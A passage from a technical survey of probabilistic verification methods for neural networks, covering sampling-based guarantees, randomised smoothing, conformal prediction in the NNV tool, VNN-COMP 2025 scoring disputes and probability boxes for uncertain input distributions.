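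A Yes from PROVERO at θ = 0.001 is weaker than ERAN's "holds", though, because it allows one nearby image in a thousand to fail, and an attacker needs only one. Baluta and colleagues argue that the share of failures still indicates how hard an attack will be. For each image, they found the largest region in which PROVERO certified a share below 0.001, and compared its size with the smallest change that two well-known attacks needed. The average correlations were 0.86 and 0.84, on 25 images per network. The share is therefore useful for comparing two networks, but it does not bound what a determined attacker can do to either.

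### SAVER: how far the safe set must move

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) is a Python toolbox that checks whether a requirement holds and, if it fails, computes how much looser it would have to be to pass. The user describes a safe set of outputs, either a ball or a region with flat sides, and chooses a required probability 1 − Δ and a confidence level 1 − β (β corresponds to δ). SAVER calculates how many samples are needed. The user then runs the network, or a whole simulator, that many times and passes the outputs to SAVER.

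For each output, SAVER computes the signed distance to the edge of the safe set, which is negative inside the set and positive outside. In the two-input example, the safe set is every output up to 1.5, so an output of 1.8 has a signed distance of 0.3. This reduces each run to one number, which must be zero or less with probability at least 1 − Δ for the requirement to hold. SAVER offers two ways to check this.

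The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, from 1956, bounds the gap between the sampled and true cumulative distributions of the signed distance. With N = ln(2/β)/(2ε²) samples, the two differ by at most ε everywhere, with confidence 1 − β. The user can then use the same samples to estimate the probability at any distance.

Scenario optimisation looks for the smallest enlargement that puts every sampled output inside the set. This is simply the largest signed distance in the sample. If it is zero or less, the original set passes and can even shrink. The sample size is

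N = (1/Δ) × e/(e − 1) × (ln(1/β) + 1),

where the final 1 counts the quantities to optimise, here only the enlargement. This grows with 1/Δ, while the DKW count grows with 1/ε².

Scenario optimisation needs few samples but is pessimistic, because it keeps every sample inside the set. Suppose the user of the two-input example asks for 95% probability at 95% confidence. The network meets the requirement 96.9% of the time, so it should pass. Scenario optimisation needs only 127 samples, but there is about a 98% chance that at least one of them exceeds 1.5. SAVER will then propose a looser limit, typically around 1.8. The DKW method with ε = 0.01 needs 18,445 samples and will almost certainly confirm the original limit of 1.5.

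Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues give three examples, all at 99.9% confidence.

| Example | Required probability | DKW samples | Scenario samples | Original safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 4 inputs and 20 neurons | 99.9% | 3,800,452 | 12,510 | Passes |
| Digit classifier, noisy image of a 7 | 99% | 38,005 | 1,251 | Fails |
| Aircraft steered by a camera network | 90% | 381 | 126 | Fails |

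The small network receives inputs from a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that it has no defined mean. The safe set was a deliberately large ball of radius 20,000. SAVER shrank the radius to 767 with the DKW method and 16,221 with scenario optimisation. Heavy tails explain much of the difference, since the largest of 12,510 outputs is likely to be very large. The DKW result also has a weaker guarantee. SAVER takes the new radius from the point where the sampled curve reaches 1 − Δ, but the true curve may be ε lower, and ε equals Δ in all three examples. The guaranteed probability for the smaller ball is therefore 99.8% rather than 99.9%. In the aircraft example, the same gap lowers the guarantee from 90% to 80%.

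The scenario counts are higher than necessary. All N signed distances fall below the true 99.9% point with probability 0.999ᴺ, so 6,905 samples would be enough, the same number as in the zero-failure rule.

The aircraft example applies the method to a whole system rather than a network alone. A simulated Cessna taxis at 5 metres per second. A network estimates its position and heading from wing-camera images with added noise, and a simple controller steers. The aircraft starts 5 metres from the centreline and should be within 1 metre of it after 100 metres, but it missed this limit too often to pass. SAVER widened the limit to 1.9 metres with the DKW method and 2.25 metres with scenario optimisation. The 381 simulator runs took two hours. At that rate, a tenfold smaller ε would have taken about eight days.

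### Rare failures and multi-level splitting

None of these methods helps much when a failure occurs once in ten million inputs, because a random sample of ordinary size will probably contain no failures. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapts multi-level splitting, which physicists developed around 1950. This technique replaces one tiny probability with a product of larger ones. The user supplies a score s(x) that reaches zero exactly when an input breaks the requirement and is further below zero the safer the input.

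1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution and score them.
2. Set a level that a fixed share of them reach, say the best 10%. That share estimates the probability of reaching the level.
3. Discard the inputs below the level and copy the survivors until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps (Metropolis–Hastings steps), rejecting any step that would drop it below the level. The steps spread the copies over the region above the level in proportion to the input distribution.
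5. Repeat from step 2 with the new inputs. When the level reaches zero, multiply the shares together.

In the two-input example, the score is f(x) − 1.5. The best 10% of inputs have outputs above about 1.11, and 31% of those exceed 1.5, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.3125, which is 1/32. Splitting has little benefit here. If the requirement were f(x) ≤ 1.999 instead, the violation probability would be one in eight million, and random testing would need about eight million runs to find one failure. Splitting estimates this probability as the product of six factors of 0.1 and one of 0.125, which takes about 70,000 runs with 1,000 inputs and ten steps for each copy. The surviving inputs are real counterexamples.

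The estimate has no finite-sample guarantee like PROVERO's. The copies in step 3 start out identical and behave like independent draws only after enough random steps, and the number needed for a given network is unknown. If the violations sit in a small pocket that the score does not lead towards, as those caused by a backdoor might, the early levels can discard every input near the pocket, and the later levels will then miss it. Clopper–Pearson intervals do not apply to such samples. Cohen and colleagues, whose method comes next, considered the technique and left it out for this reason.

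When a network never breaks the requirement, the level keeps rising without ever reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. They acknowledge that this is only a statistical estimate, because the minimum limits the estimate the algorithm would have reported, not the true probability of failure.

### Randomised smoothing: a guarantee for a different classifier

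Sampling can also support a claim about every input in a region, provided that the user is willing to change the network. In randomised smoothing, a new classifier g takes an input x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its numbers many times over, runs the original classifier f on every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if f gives label A to the noisy copies with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then g returns A for every input within a distance

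R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Distance here is ordinary straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, a p of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a p of 0.99 gives 1.16.

The proof takes the worst classifier that fits the known facts. Suppose an attacker moves x by a vector v of length d. All that is known about f is that it answers A on a region with probability at least p under noise centred on x. The attacker hopes that this region loses as much probability as possible when the centre moves to x + v. At any point, the ratio between the moved noise density and the original one depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of v, and it rises in that direction. The region that loses the most therefore consists of everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to v. For its original probability to be p, that boundary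 must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the centre is d closer to it, and the probability of A becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This probability exceeds one half, so A still wins the vote, exactly when d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone, because the flat-boundary classifier is consistent with p and its majority vote changes for any larger d.

The two-input example has such a boundary if we treat it as a classifier with the labels "up to 1.5" and "above 1.5". The point (0.5, 0.5) lies 0.354 from the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. With σ = 0.25, noisy copies of the point stay on the same side of the line with probability 0.921, and σΦ⁻¹(0.921) gives 0.354, the exact distance.

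For a real network, p is unknown, so the tool estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and puts a lower confidence limit into the formula. The number of copies limits the radius. If 1,000 copies all receive label A, the zero-failure rule gives p ≥ 0.9931 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 2.46σ. If 100,000 copies all receive label A, the radius is still only 3.81σ. In one respect this δ is easier to defend than PROVERO's or SAVER's results, because the user generates the noise and knows its distribution exactly. The certificate gives no information about which inputs will arrive in use.

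However, the guarantee applies only to g, not to f. The original network may mislabel an image barely different from x even when g is provably constant around x, because a few misclassified points hardly change the vote. Using the guarantee therefore requires deploying g, which means running the network many times for every prediction and accepting lower accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly labelled at every point within radius 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered images. For radius 3, they certified 12% of images, and accuracy on unaltered images was 44%. A radius of 1 allows an attacker to change a thousand pixel values by 8 each, on a scale of 0 to 255.

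In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs, and it was still a standard point of comparison in 2025. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) compared it with CROWN, which proves bounds for the original network, and with the paper's own method, PT-LiRPA, on seven small networks for digits and colour photographs. Smoothing certified larger changes than CROWN on all seven. PT-LiRPA beat smoothing on six, but on the deepest photograph network smoothing certified changes a third larger than PT-LiRPA did. The test used only ten images per network. It also measured the largest change to any single input, whereas Gaussian smoothing gives a radius in straight-line distance, so the ranking depends partly on the conversion. NNV and n2v, the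 2026 competition entrants with a statistical fallback, use conformal prediction instead, which leaves the network unchanged. Smoothing remains an option for someone who can choose what to deploy, but it cannot certify a network that is already fixed.

### PT-LiRPA: samples inside a verifier

PT-LiRPA uses sampling inside an ordinary verifier. It runs random inputs from the region through the network and replaces the proven range of each neuron's weighted sum with the smallest and largest values observed. The verifier then computes its linear bounds as usual, splitting the problem where necessary.

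A sampled range is nearly always too narrow because the samples are unlikely to include the extremes. In the two-input example, s = x₁ + x₂ runs from −2 to 2, but 10,000 random inputs typically give a range of about −1.976 to 1.976. The upper line for the ReLU then becomes (s + 1.976)/2, which is at most 1.988 over the square. A verifier using this line would certify that f(x) ≤ 1.99, even though f(1, 1) = 2. PT-LiRPA begins with a search for counterexamples, which would expose the error here but might miss one in a large network.

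Marzari and colleagues offer two guarantees for the bounds. The weaker one allows the bounds to fail on a small share of inputs, 1 − R. Its sample size for one neuron again follows the zero-failure rule, which gives 4,603 samples for R = 0.999 at 99% confidence. That formula is correct for a range with one sampled end, but a range with two needs about 6,600 samples. The difference matters little in their main experiments, which used 350,000.

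The stronger guarantee covers every input in the region. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, to widen each end of a sampled range by an amount that depends on how closely the most extreme samples cluster. If each widened end is wrong with probability at most q, all the ranges of a network with m neurons are right with probability at least 1 − 2mq. But the widening formula holds only in the limit of large samples and for sufficiently smooth functions, and ReLU networks are not smooth enough until the verifier has split their neurons. In a small example by Marzari and colleagues, the widened output range ended at 18.83, below the true maximum of 18.89. The linear bounds computed from the sampled ranges did contain the true maximum, because such bounds overestimate the range.

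The gain is largest on networks that are hard for ordinary verifiers. Marzari and colleagues added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and ran both versions on four benchmarks from the 2022 and 2023 competitions.

| Benchmark | Problems | Unknown, α,β-CROWN | Unknown, with PT-LiRPA | Time, α,β-CROWN | Time, with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, one requirement | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 s | 16 s |
| tllVerifyBench | 32 | 0 | 0 | 90 s | 92 s |
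| CIFAR_biasfield | 72 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 24 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

On the two image benchmarks, PT-LiRPA was more than three times as fast and left nothing undecided. Sampling added less than half a second per network in the comparison on the seven small networks, which used 350,000 samples each time.

All eight new verdicts are "holds", and no proof confirms any of them. Marzari and colleagues describe the loss of confidence as 0.01%, but they state a confidence level of at least 99%, which allows up to a 1% chance of error on each requirement. Over the 71 "holds" verdicts on CIFAR_biasfield, that permits an average of 0.7 false ones. The true figure could be higher because the 99% covers only one round of sampling, while PT-LiRPA draws new samples, with a new chance of error, for every piece that the verifier splits off. Sampling error does not affect "violated"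 verdicts that come with a counterexample.

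## A probabilistic mode inside a formal verifier: NNV and conformal prediction

Like PT-LiRPA, the MATLAB tool NNV (Neural Network Verification), from Vanderbilt University, combines sampling with formal verification. Its first version, from 2020, gave only sound verdicts. By 2025 its developers had added a second mode, which samples the network and attaches two probabilities to its verdict. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the third version, which combines this mode with the rest of the tool and adds other modes, such as one for networks whose weights may vary.

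### Star sets and where they run out

To verify a requirement, NNV computes a reachable set, which contains every output the network can produce from the stated inputs. It then checks whether this set overlaps the outputs that the requirement forbids. NNV stores a set as a star set, the collection of all points

c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ,

where c is a centre, the v's are directions, and a list of linear constraints limits the coefficients α. In the two-input example, the input square has its centre at (0, 0), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients between −1 and 1. Adding the two inputs gives α₁ + α₂, which is again a star set. NNV's exact method then splits the set at zero, as BaB-prob does, by adding a constraint to each half. The half where α₁ + α₂ is positive reaches 2, past the limit of 1.5.

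Every neuron whose sum can take either sign may double the number of star sets. Tumlin and colleagues gave the exact method 15 minutes for each of 20 ACAS Xu problems, and it ran out of time on nine. A faster method, which encloses both halves of a split in a single set, took 0.7 seconds on average but left seven undecided. On 30 problems with convolutional image networks, the faster method found ten violations and proved no properties. The probabilistic mode avoids this growth because it only runs the network, so its running time depends on the time per run and the number of runs.

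### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

Conformal prediction, which verification papers also call conformal inference, turns a sample of scores into a limit for the next one. A score is any single number that summarises one run of the network, with larger values for less typical runs. In the two-input example, the output itself can serve as the score.

The tool draws m inputs independently from a chosen distribution, runs the network on each, and sorts the m scores from smallest to largest. These runs form the calibration set. Now suppose one more input arrives from the same distribution. All m + 1 scores come from the same process, so the new one is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined order. It therefore lies at or below the ℓ-th smallest calibration score with probability ℓ/(m + 1), or more if scores tie. To make this probability at least 1 − ε, the tool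 uses the rank

ℓ = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration runs and ε = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. This argument needs no formula for the distribution and no knowledge of the network's structure.

In the two-input example with uniform inputs, the output exceeds a value t between 0 and 2 with probability (2 − t)²/8. This formula gives the threshold that a very large calibration set would produce.

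| Coverage | Threshold on the output | Does the requirement f(x) ≤ 1.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | Yes |
| 95% | 1.37 | Yes |
| 99% | 1.72 | No |
| 99.9% | 1.91 | No |

The answer changes at 96.9% coverage, the probability that the network meets its requirement. A user who asks for 90% coverage gets a pass even though the network has a known counterexample at (1, 1). The pass is correct, but it covers only 90% of random inputs.

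### Coverage on average and coverage with confidence

The probability ℓ/(m + 1), called marginal coverage, is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. A user has only one calibration set, and its coverage may be above or below this average. With 99 runs and rank 90, the average is 90%, but about 46% of calibration sets produce a threshold that covers less than 90% of future inputs.

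A stricter guarantee treats the two draws separately. Let t* be the value that a score stays at or below with probability exactly 1 − ε. The threshold falls short of t* only if at least ℓ calibration scores lie below t*, which means that at most m − ℓ lie above it. Each score lies above t* with probability ε, so the chance of a short threshold is the binomial probability of m − ℓ or fewer "hits" in m tries. The cumulative beta distribution gives the same number, and papers usually write the guarantee as

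Pr[coverage ≥ 1 − ε] ≥ 1 − betacdf₁₋ε(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ).

The probability on the left is over the draw of the calibration set, and the coverage inside it is over new inputs. They correspond to δ and ε, respectively, in the zero-failure rule.

NNV3 asks for 99.9% on both levels and uses 9,230 calibration runs with the threshold at rank m − 1, the second largest score. The threshold is too low only if none or one of the 9,230 scores lies above t*:

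0.999⁹²³⁰ + 9,230 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹²²⁹ ≈ 0.00010 + 0.00090 = 0.00100.

The exact sum is 0.0009994, and with one run fewer it would exceed 0.001. If the tool used the largest score instead, the 6,905 runs of the zero-failure rule would be enough. The extra 2,325 runs let it ignore the largest score, so one outlier cannot set the size of the reachable set. If the tool had used the marginal formula with the same 9,230 runs, it would have chosen rank 9,222, and only about 57% of calibration sets would have reached 99.9% coverage.

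### One score for thousands of outputs

Most networks have many outputs. A segmentation network, which assigns a label such as road, pedestrian or lung to every pixel of an image, returns at least one number per pixel. Suppose a tool gives every pixel of a 512-by-512 image its own guarantee of 99.9%. Different pixels may fail on different inputs, so the only general way to combine the guarantees is the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities. Here the sum is 262, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Reaching 99.9% for the whole image this way requires a failure probability below four in a billion for each pixel, and therefore at least 1.8 billion runs without a failure.

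Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe an earlier method of theirs that avoids this by taking the maximum over all outputs before computing any threshold.

1. Draw a training set of inputs and run the network. For each output k, record the average cₖ and the largest distance τₖ from that average.
2. Draw a separate calibration set. For each run, divide every output's distance from its average by τₖ, and keep the largest of these ratios as the score.
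3. Find the threshold R at the chosen rank. The reachable set is the box in which each output k lies between cₖ − τₖR and cₖ + τₖR.

A new output vector lies inside the box exactly when its score is at most R, so one coverage statement holds for all its components together, however many there are. Dividing by τₖ stops the components with the widest range from dominating the score. The two sets must be separate because the averages and distances fit the data that produced them, so scores from that data would be too small.

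### From a box to a clipping block

A box can be valid but too loose to be useful, because it ignores how outputs depend on each other. In the earlier network with the neurons ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), where s = x₁ + x₂, the two values never sum to more than 2. A box with 99% coverage reaches about 1.8 for each neuron, so it contains the impossible point (1.8, 1.8), where the sum is 3.6. With thousands of outputs, most of the box may consist of impossible points.

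The second version of the method trains a small ReLU network g, the surrogate, to imitate the large network f on sampled inputs. Because g is small, NNV can compute its reachable set with sound methods. It then applies the box method to the error f − g instead of to f. Every output of f is an output of g plus an error, so adding the error box to each point of g's reachable set gives a set for f with the same coverage and confidence. This set is no longer a plain box, and the error box is small if the surrogate is accurate.

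In the two-input example, using a surrogate makes the verdict stricter. A surrogate that copies f perfectly has a reachable set from 0 to 2, so the requirement fails at every coverage level, even 90%. This happens because the surrogate's reachable set covers all inputs, including the rare ones near (1, 1), and only the error depends on sampling.

According to Hashemi and colleagues, this version has trouble with large images. The surrogate needs one input for every value that may change, which makes it hard to train, and NNV ran out of time or memory when computing the surrogate's reachable set. If the surrogate approximates f poorly, the error box becomes large. This version also limits changes to a fixed range for each pixel value, because star sets have flat sides.

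Their replacement, the clipping block, needs no training. The tool runs f on a few thousand sampled inputs and takes the convex hull of the outputs, the smallest convex set that contains them all. The surrogate g runs f and then moves the result to the nearest point of the hull, so its reachable set is the hull. The error is the distance moved, which is zero when f's output already lies in the hull. In the two-input example, 4,000 sampled outputs give a hull from 0 to about 1.96. The block moves an output of 1.98 down to 1.96, an error of 0.02.

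Finding the nearest point is a linear programming problem, which takes a lot of computation when the output has millions of numbers. Hashemi and colleagues therefore first compress the outputs with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the outputs vary most. The calibration step measures the error after compression and clipping, so poor compression widens the set but does not invalidate it.

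They tested the guarantee on a network with 60 layers, 784 inputs and two outputs. With 200,000 calibration runs and the threshold at rank 199,998, the expected share of new outputs outside the set is about 15 in a million. Among a million new runs, 13 outputs fell outside the box and 12 fell outside the clipping block's set, which was visibly tighter than the box.

However, the clipping block removes the only part of the surrogate method that covered every input, because its hull is built only from the outputs of sampled inputs. Both versions have the same formal guarantee, but with clipping, an unusual input can affect the result only if it is sampled.

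### Results on segmentation networks

Hashemi and colleagues applied the method to segmentation networks with 5 to 66 million weights. For each image, they defined a set of changes, such as darkening selected bright pixels by independent amounts or altering the whole image within a fixed distance. A pixel counts as robust if its label scores higher than every other label throughout the reachable set, and as unknown if the score ranges overlap.

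| Images | Weights | Numbers in the output | Calibration runs | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (lung) | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 minutes |
| Eye scans (OCTA-500) | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 minutes |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8.3 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 minutes |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 2.5 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 minutes |

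The first three rows use the clipping block and the last uses the plain box. The reported confidence is 99.7% throughout, although the formula gives 99.9% for 921 runs. Running time depends mainly on the time per run and the number of calibration runs, and hardly on the size of the allowed changes.

On Cityscapes, the original method for extending randomised smoothing to segmentation left between 7% and 39% of pixels undecided, and an improved version left 5% to 28%. For the same distances, the conformal box left less than 0.08% undecided.

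These figures measure different things, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. Smoothing covers every change within the given distance, but for a smoothed version of the network, while the conformal box covers random changes drawn uniformly within that distance, for the original network. A Cityscapes image has 6.3 million input values. If they run from 0 to 1, a random change at the largest distance tested (0.82) alters each value by about 0.0003, less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so it is unsurprising that almost every pixel keeps its label. An attacker could stay within the same distance and change a few chosen values drastically.

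The paper's measure of looseness has a similar bias. It compares the width of the reachable set with the range of outputs from a million random inputs, so a set wide enough to include an attacker's outputs would look needlessly loose.

### What UNSAT means in NNV3

Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV3's probabilistic mode on TinyYOLO, a small object detector from the verification competition. The network takes 52 by 52 pixel images in three colours and returns 21,125 numbers that describe possible objects and their positions. To meet each requirement, it must still detect a given object when every colour value can change by up to 1/255. NNV3 first searches at random for a counterexample. If it finds none, it trains a surrogate, calibrates the error box with 9,230 runs, and checks the resulting set.

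To show that the method is feasible, Tumlin and colleagues tested it on three of the benchmark's 72 requirements, chosen at random. NNV3 returned UNSAT for all three, in 132, 112 and 111 seconds on a high-end graphics card. Three out of three is weak evidence of how often the method succeeds, since it is compatible at 95% confidence with a success rate as low as 37%.

In sound mode, UNSAT means that no input breaks the requirement. In probabilistic mode, it means that the computed set doesn't overlap the forbidden outputs, but that set may leave out the outputs of some inputs. NNV3 has then established with 99.9% confidence that a random input from the sampling distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of meeting the requirement. Both results get the same label because the conformal step produces an ordinary star set, which the tool's usual checking routine accepts. Tumlin and colleagues say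 that any analysis containing a conformal step inherits that step's coverage and confidence.

For a single requirement, plain testing gives the same guarantee with less computation. If the reachable set avoids the forbidden outputs, at least 9,229 of the 9,230 calibration runs met the requirement, because at most one run can lie outside the set. A tester who decides in advance to allow at most one failure in 9,230 runs can make the same claim without a surrogate or a reachable set. Computing the set is worthwhile when a user has several requirements, because one coverage statement applies to them all, or when a later analysis needs the range of outputs and not just a verdict.

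Sound tools can verify much of this benchmark. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN, which came first overall, proved 61 of the 72 TinyYOLO requirements, NeuralSAT proved 52, and PyRAT proved 40.

### The competition's scoring and NNV's verdicts

NNV entered VNN-COMP 2025 with the conformal mode among its methods and placed fifth of seven. The competition awarded 10 points for a correct verdict of either kind, deducted 150 for an incorrect one, and gave nothing for "unknown" or a timeout (Kaulen et al.). If a tool's "holds" is right with probability p, answering earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average. This is positive when p exceeds 150/160, or 93.75%, so above that probability a tool gains on average by answering "holds" without a proof.

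The incentive to guess can be even stronger on a benchmark where a tool would otherwise solve nothing. Each benchmark counts equally, with the best tool's total scaled to 100, and the published tables show negative totals as zero, so guessing on such a benchmark cannot lower the tool's score.

The clearest case is a benchmark of 200 requirements for two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs. NNV reported that 190 of them held, while α,β-CROWN proved 100 and reported counterexamples for 29. Since 190 and 29 add up to 19 more than the 200 requirements, the tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. Whether NNV was penalised for this depended on how strictly the organisers checked the counterexamples.

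| | Counterexample must break the requirement exactly | Counterexample may miss by up to 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| NNV's "holds" verdicts counted as correct | 190 | 171 |
| NNV's "holds" verdicts counted as wrong | 0 | 19 |
| NNV's points on the benchmark | 1,900 | −1,140 |
| NNV's overall score and place | 796.4, fifth | 697.3, sixth |

NNV came first on this benchmark under the exact check and last under the other check. Without the 100 points it earned here, it would have finished behind nnenum overall.

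The tables list verdicts only by tool, so they do not show directly that the conformal mode produced the 19 disputed verdicts, but it almost certainly did. NNV proved nothing on a benchmark with a similar classifier for slightly larger photographs, and its sound methods proved only half as many ACAS Xu requirements as the leading tools. Those methods are therefore very unlikely to have proved 71 more CIFAR-100 requirements than α,β-CROWN did. NNV's developers also describe the conformal mode as their method for larger networks.

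NNV left ten requirements undecided and answered "holds" on 19 for which another tool had found a counterexample. Together these are all 29 requirements with a reported counterexample, so NNV answered "holds" on about two-thirds of those and on every one of the other 171. The benchmark's proposers had deliberately chosen the set so that about 18% of requirements had counterexamples, which would be about 36 of the 200, so a few of the remaining 171 verdicts may also be false.

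On TinyYOLO, NNV reported "holds" for 71 requirements, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. α,β-CROWN left at least ten of them unproved. NNV's verdicts may all be correct, but there was no way to confirm this in the competition.

The competition's input format made it difficult for NNV to answer more precisely. In 2025, the VNN-LIB specification files consisted of conditions on the inputs and outputs, joined by "and" and "or", with no place for an input distribution or a required probability. The scoring likewise recognises only "holds", "violated" and no answer. A tool that has shown 99.9% coverage must therefore either report "holds" without a proof or give up the points. The same was true of SobolBox, the entrant that reports UNSAT after a failed search.

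### Counterexamples that depend on the hardware

The table has two columns of results because some counterexamples violated a requirement on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results, and that only fifth and sixth place differed between them.

In the two-input example, the input (0.75, 0.75000001) gives an output of 1.50000001, which breaks the requirement in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the second input rounds to 0.75, the output is exactly 1.5, and the requirement holds. A tolerance of 0.000001 accepts this counterexample at both precisions, but it would also accept an input whose output is 1.4999995, which meets the requirement. Searches for counterexamples often stop as soon as they cross the limit, so many of their results probably lie close enough to it for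 rounding to matter.

The tolerance also raised the number of wrong verdicts for other tools. SobolBox went from 55 to 437, CORA from 2 to 20, NeuralSAT from 5 to 17, and PyRAT from none to 2. Only α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no wrong verdicts under either check.

The tolerant check was closer to the truth on one benchmark, where all 50 requirements have a planted counterexample, so every "holds" verdict is false. CORA gave 18 such verdicts and NeuralSAT gave 12. The tolerant check counted all 30 as wrong, while the exact check counted them as correct. NNV's 19 disputed verdicts were therefore probably errors too, although a counterexample that only comes within a millionth of the limit doesn't prove that they were.

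The organisers' stricter rule for 2026 resolves such disputes in favour of the tool that reported "holds", so NNV's 19 verdicts would again have carried no penalty. The rule protects sound tools from penalties for rounding, but it also protects statistical verdicts from the kind of counterexample most likely to show that they are wrong.

### Random noise and chosen inputs

The CIFAR-100 result illustrates the main objection to this kind of guarantee, including PROVERO's, which is that it covers random inputs while an attacker can choose a rare one. If only such rare inputs break a requirement, NNV's "holds" verdict is wrong even though its probabilistic claim is true.

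The gap between random and chosen changes widens with the number of inputs. Suppose a classifier's margin, the lead of the right label over the next, responds linearly and equally to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-100 image. An attacker who pushes every value in the harmful direction gets 3,072 times the effect of changing one. Independent uniform noise mostly cancels out, and its effect has a standard deviation of √(3,072/3), or 32, in the same units. The attacker's effect is therefore 96 standard deviations from the average, while a threshold with 99.9% coverage is only about three away. In the two-input example, the worst corner is only 2.4 standard deviations away, which is why random testing finds the fault so easily. Real networks are neither linear nor equally sensitive to every pixel, so the actual gap will differ, but it is likely to be large.

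A trained surrogate could close part of this gap, because NNV computes the surrogate's reachable set over all inputs, including those an attacker would choose. The clipping block has no such set. Even with a surrogate, though, the calibration inputs almost never come near the ones an attacker would choose, so they cannot be used to measure how far the surrogate departs from the real network there.

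Hashemi and colleagues reply that they could relax the assumption of a uniform distribution. Robust conformal inference, an existing extension, covers every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. They expect it to strengthen the guarantee with a modest tradeoff, but leave this to future work.

The reply works for moderate changes in the distribution but not for an attacker. If the real input distribution is nowhere more than K times as dense as the sampling distribution, an event with probability ε under sampling has probability at most Kε in use. With ε = 0.001, coverage is still at least 99% when K = 10, but there is no guarantee when K = 1,000. An attacker who always submits the same worst input puts all the probability on one point, and no finite K is large enough. Only 100% coverage would protect against this attacker, and no finite sample can establish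 that.

For non-adversarial noise, such as camera noise, the guarantee is useful if the sampling distribution resembles the real noise. Independent uniform changes to every pixel are easy to sample, but neighbouring pixels in a real camera tend to change together when the light changes or the lens gets dirty. A user who knows the real noise distribution can sample from it instead, and the calculation stays the same.

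## When the input distribution is not fully known: probability boxes

PV, the branch-and-bound tool by Boetius and colleagues, gives guaranteed bounds only for the input distribution that the user supplies, but engineers often do not know the full distribution. For example, if two sensors recorded data on different days, an engineer can estimate how each reading varies but not how the two vary together. A sensor's manual may give its error range but not which errors are common. The methods in this section use this partial information to compute bounds that hold for every distribution consistent with it.

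### Two uniform inputs with unknown dependence

The two-input example has a violation probability of 1/32, or 0.031, if its inputs are uniform and independent. If they are uniform but their dependence is unknown, the probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25.

The lower end is the earlier case in which one input is always the negative of the other. The upper end is 0.25, because the output can exceed 1.5 only if both inputs exceed 0.5, and the first input does so with probability 0.25. The violation probability comes close to this limit when large values of one input occur with moderately large values of the other. For example, suppose x₂ = 1.51 − x₁ whenever x₁ lies between 0.51 and 1, and x₂ = x₁ otherwise. Both inputs are still uniform, and the output is 1.51 in 24.5% of cases. Moving 0.51 closer to 0.5, and 1.51 closer to 1.5 by the same amount, brings the probability as close to 0.25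 as desired. It cannot equal 0.25, because two inputs that are uniform between 0.5 and 1 have an average sum of exactly 1.5, so their sum cannot always exceed 1.5.

The worst case is twice the 1/8 that results when the two inputs are always equal. Equal inputs take their large values together, so they overshoot the limit by up to 0.5, although a small overshoot would be enough.

### Probability boxes and Dempster–Shafer structures

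A cumulative distribution function gives, for each number x, the probability that a variable is at most x. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of such functions, one lower and one upper, that represents every distribution whose function lies between them. Each distribution in the box describes aleatoric uncertainty, while the gap between the two functions describes epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose each input of the example is uniform between −c and c, and the analyst knows only that c lies between 0.8 and 1. The probability that an input is at most 0.5 is 0.75 if c = 1 and 0.8125 if c = 0.8, so the p-box runs from 0.75 to 0.8125 at x = 0.5. If the inputs are independent, the violation probability lies between 0.002 and 0.031. A p-box can also represent an input known only to lie between −1 and 1. Its lower function stays at 0 until x reaches 1, and its upper function jumps to 1 at x = −1.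 This p-box gives the same information as an ordinary verifier's input set, and the violation probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

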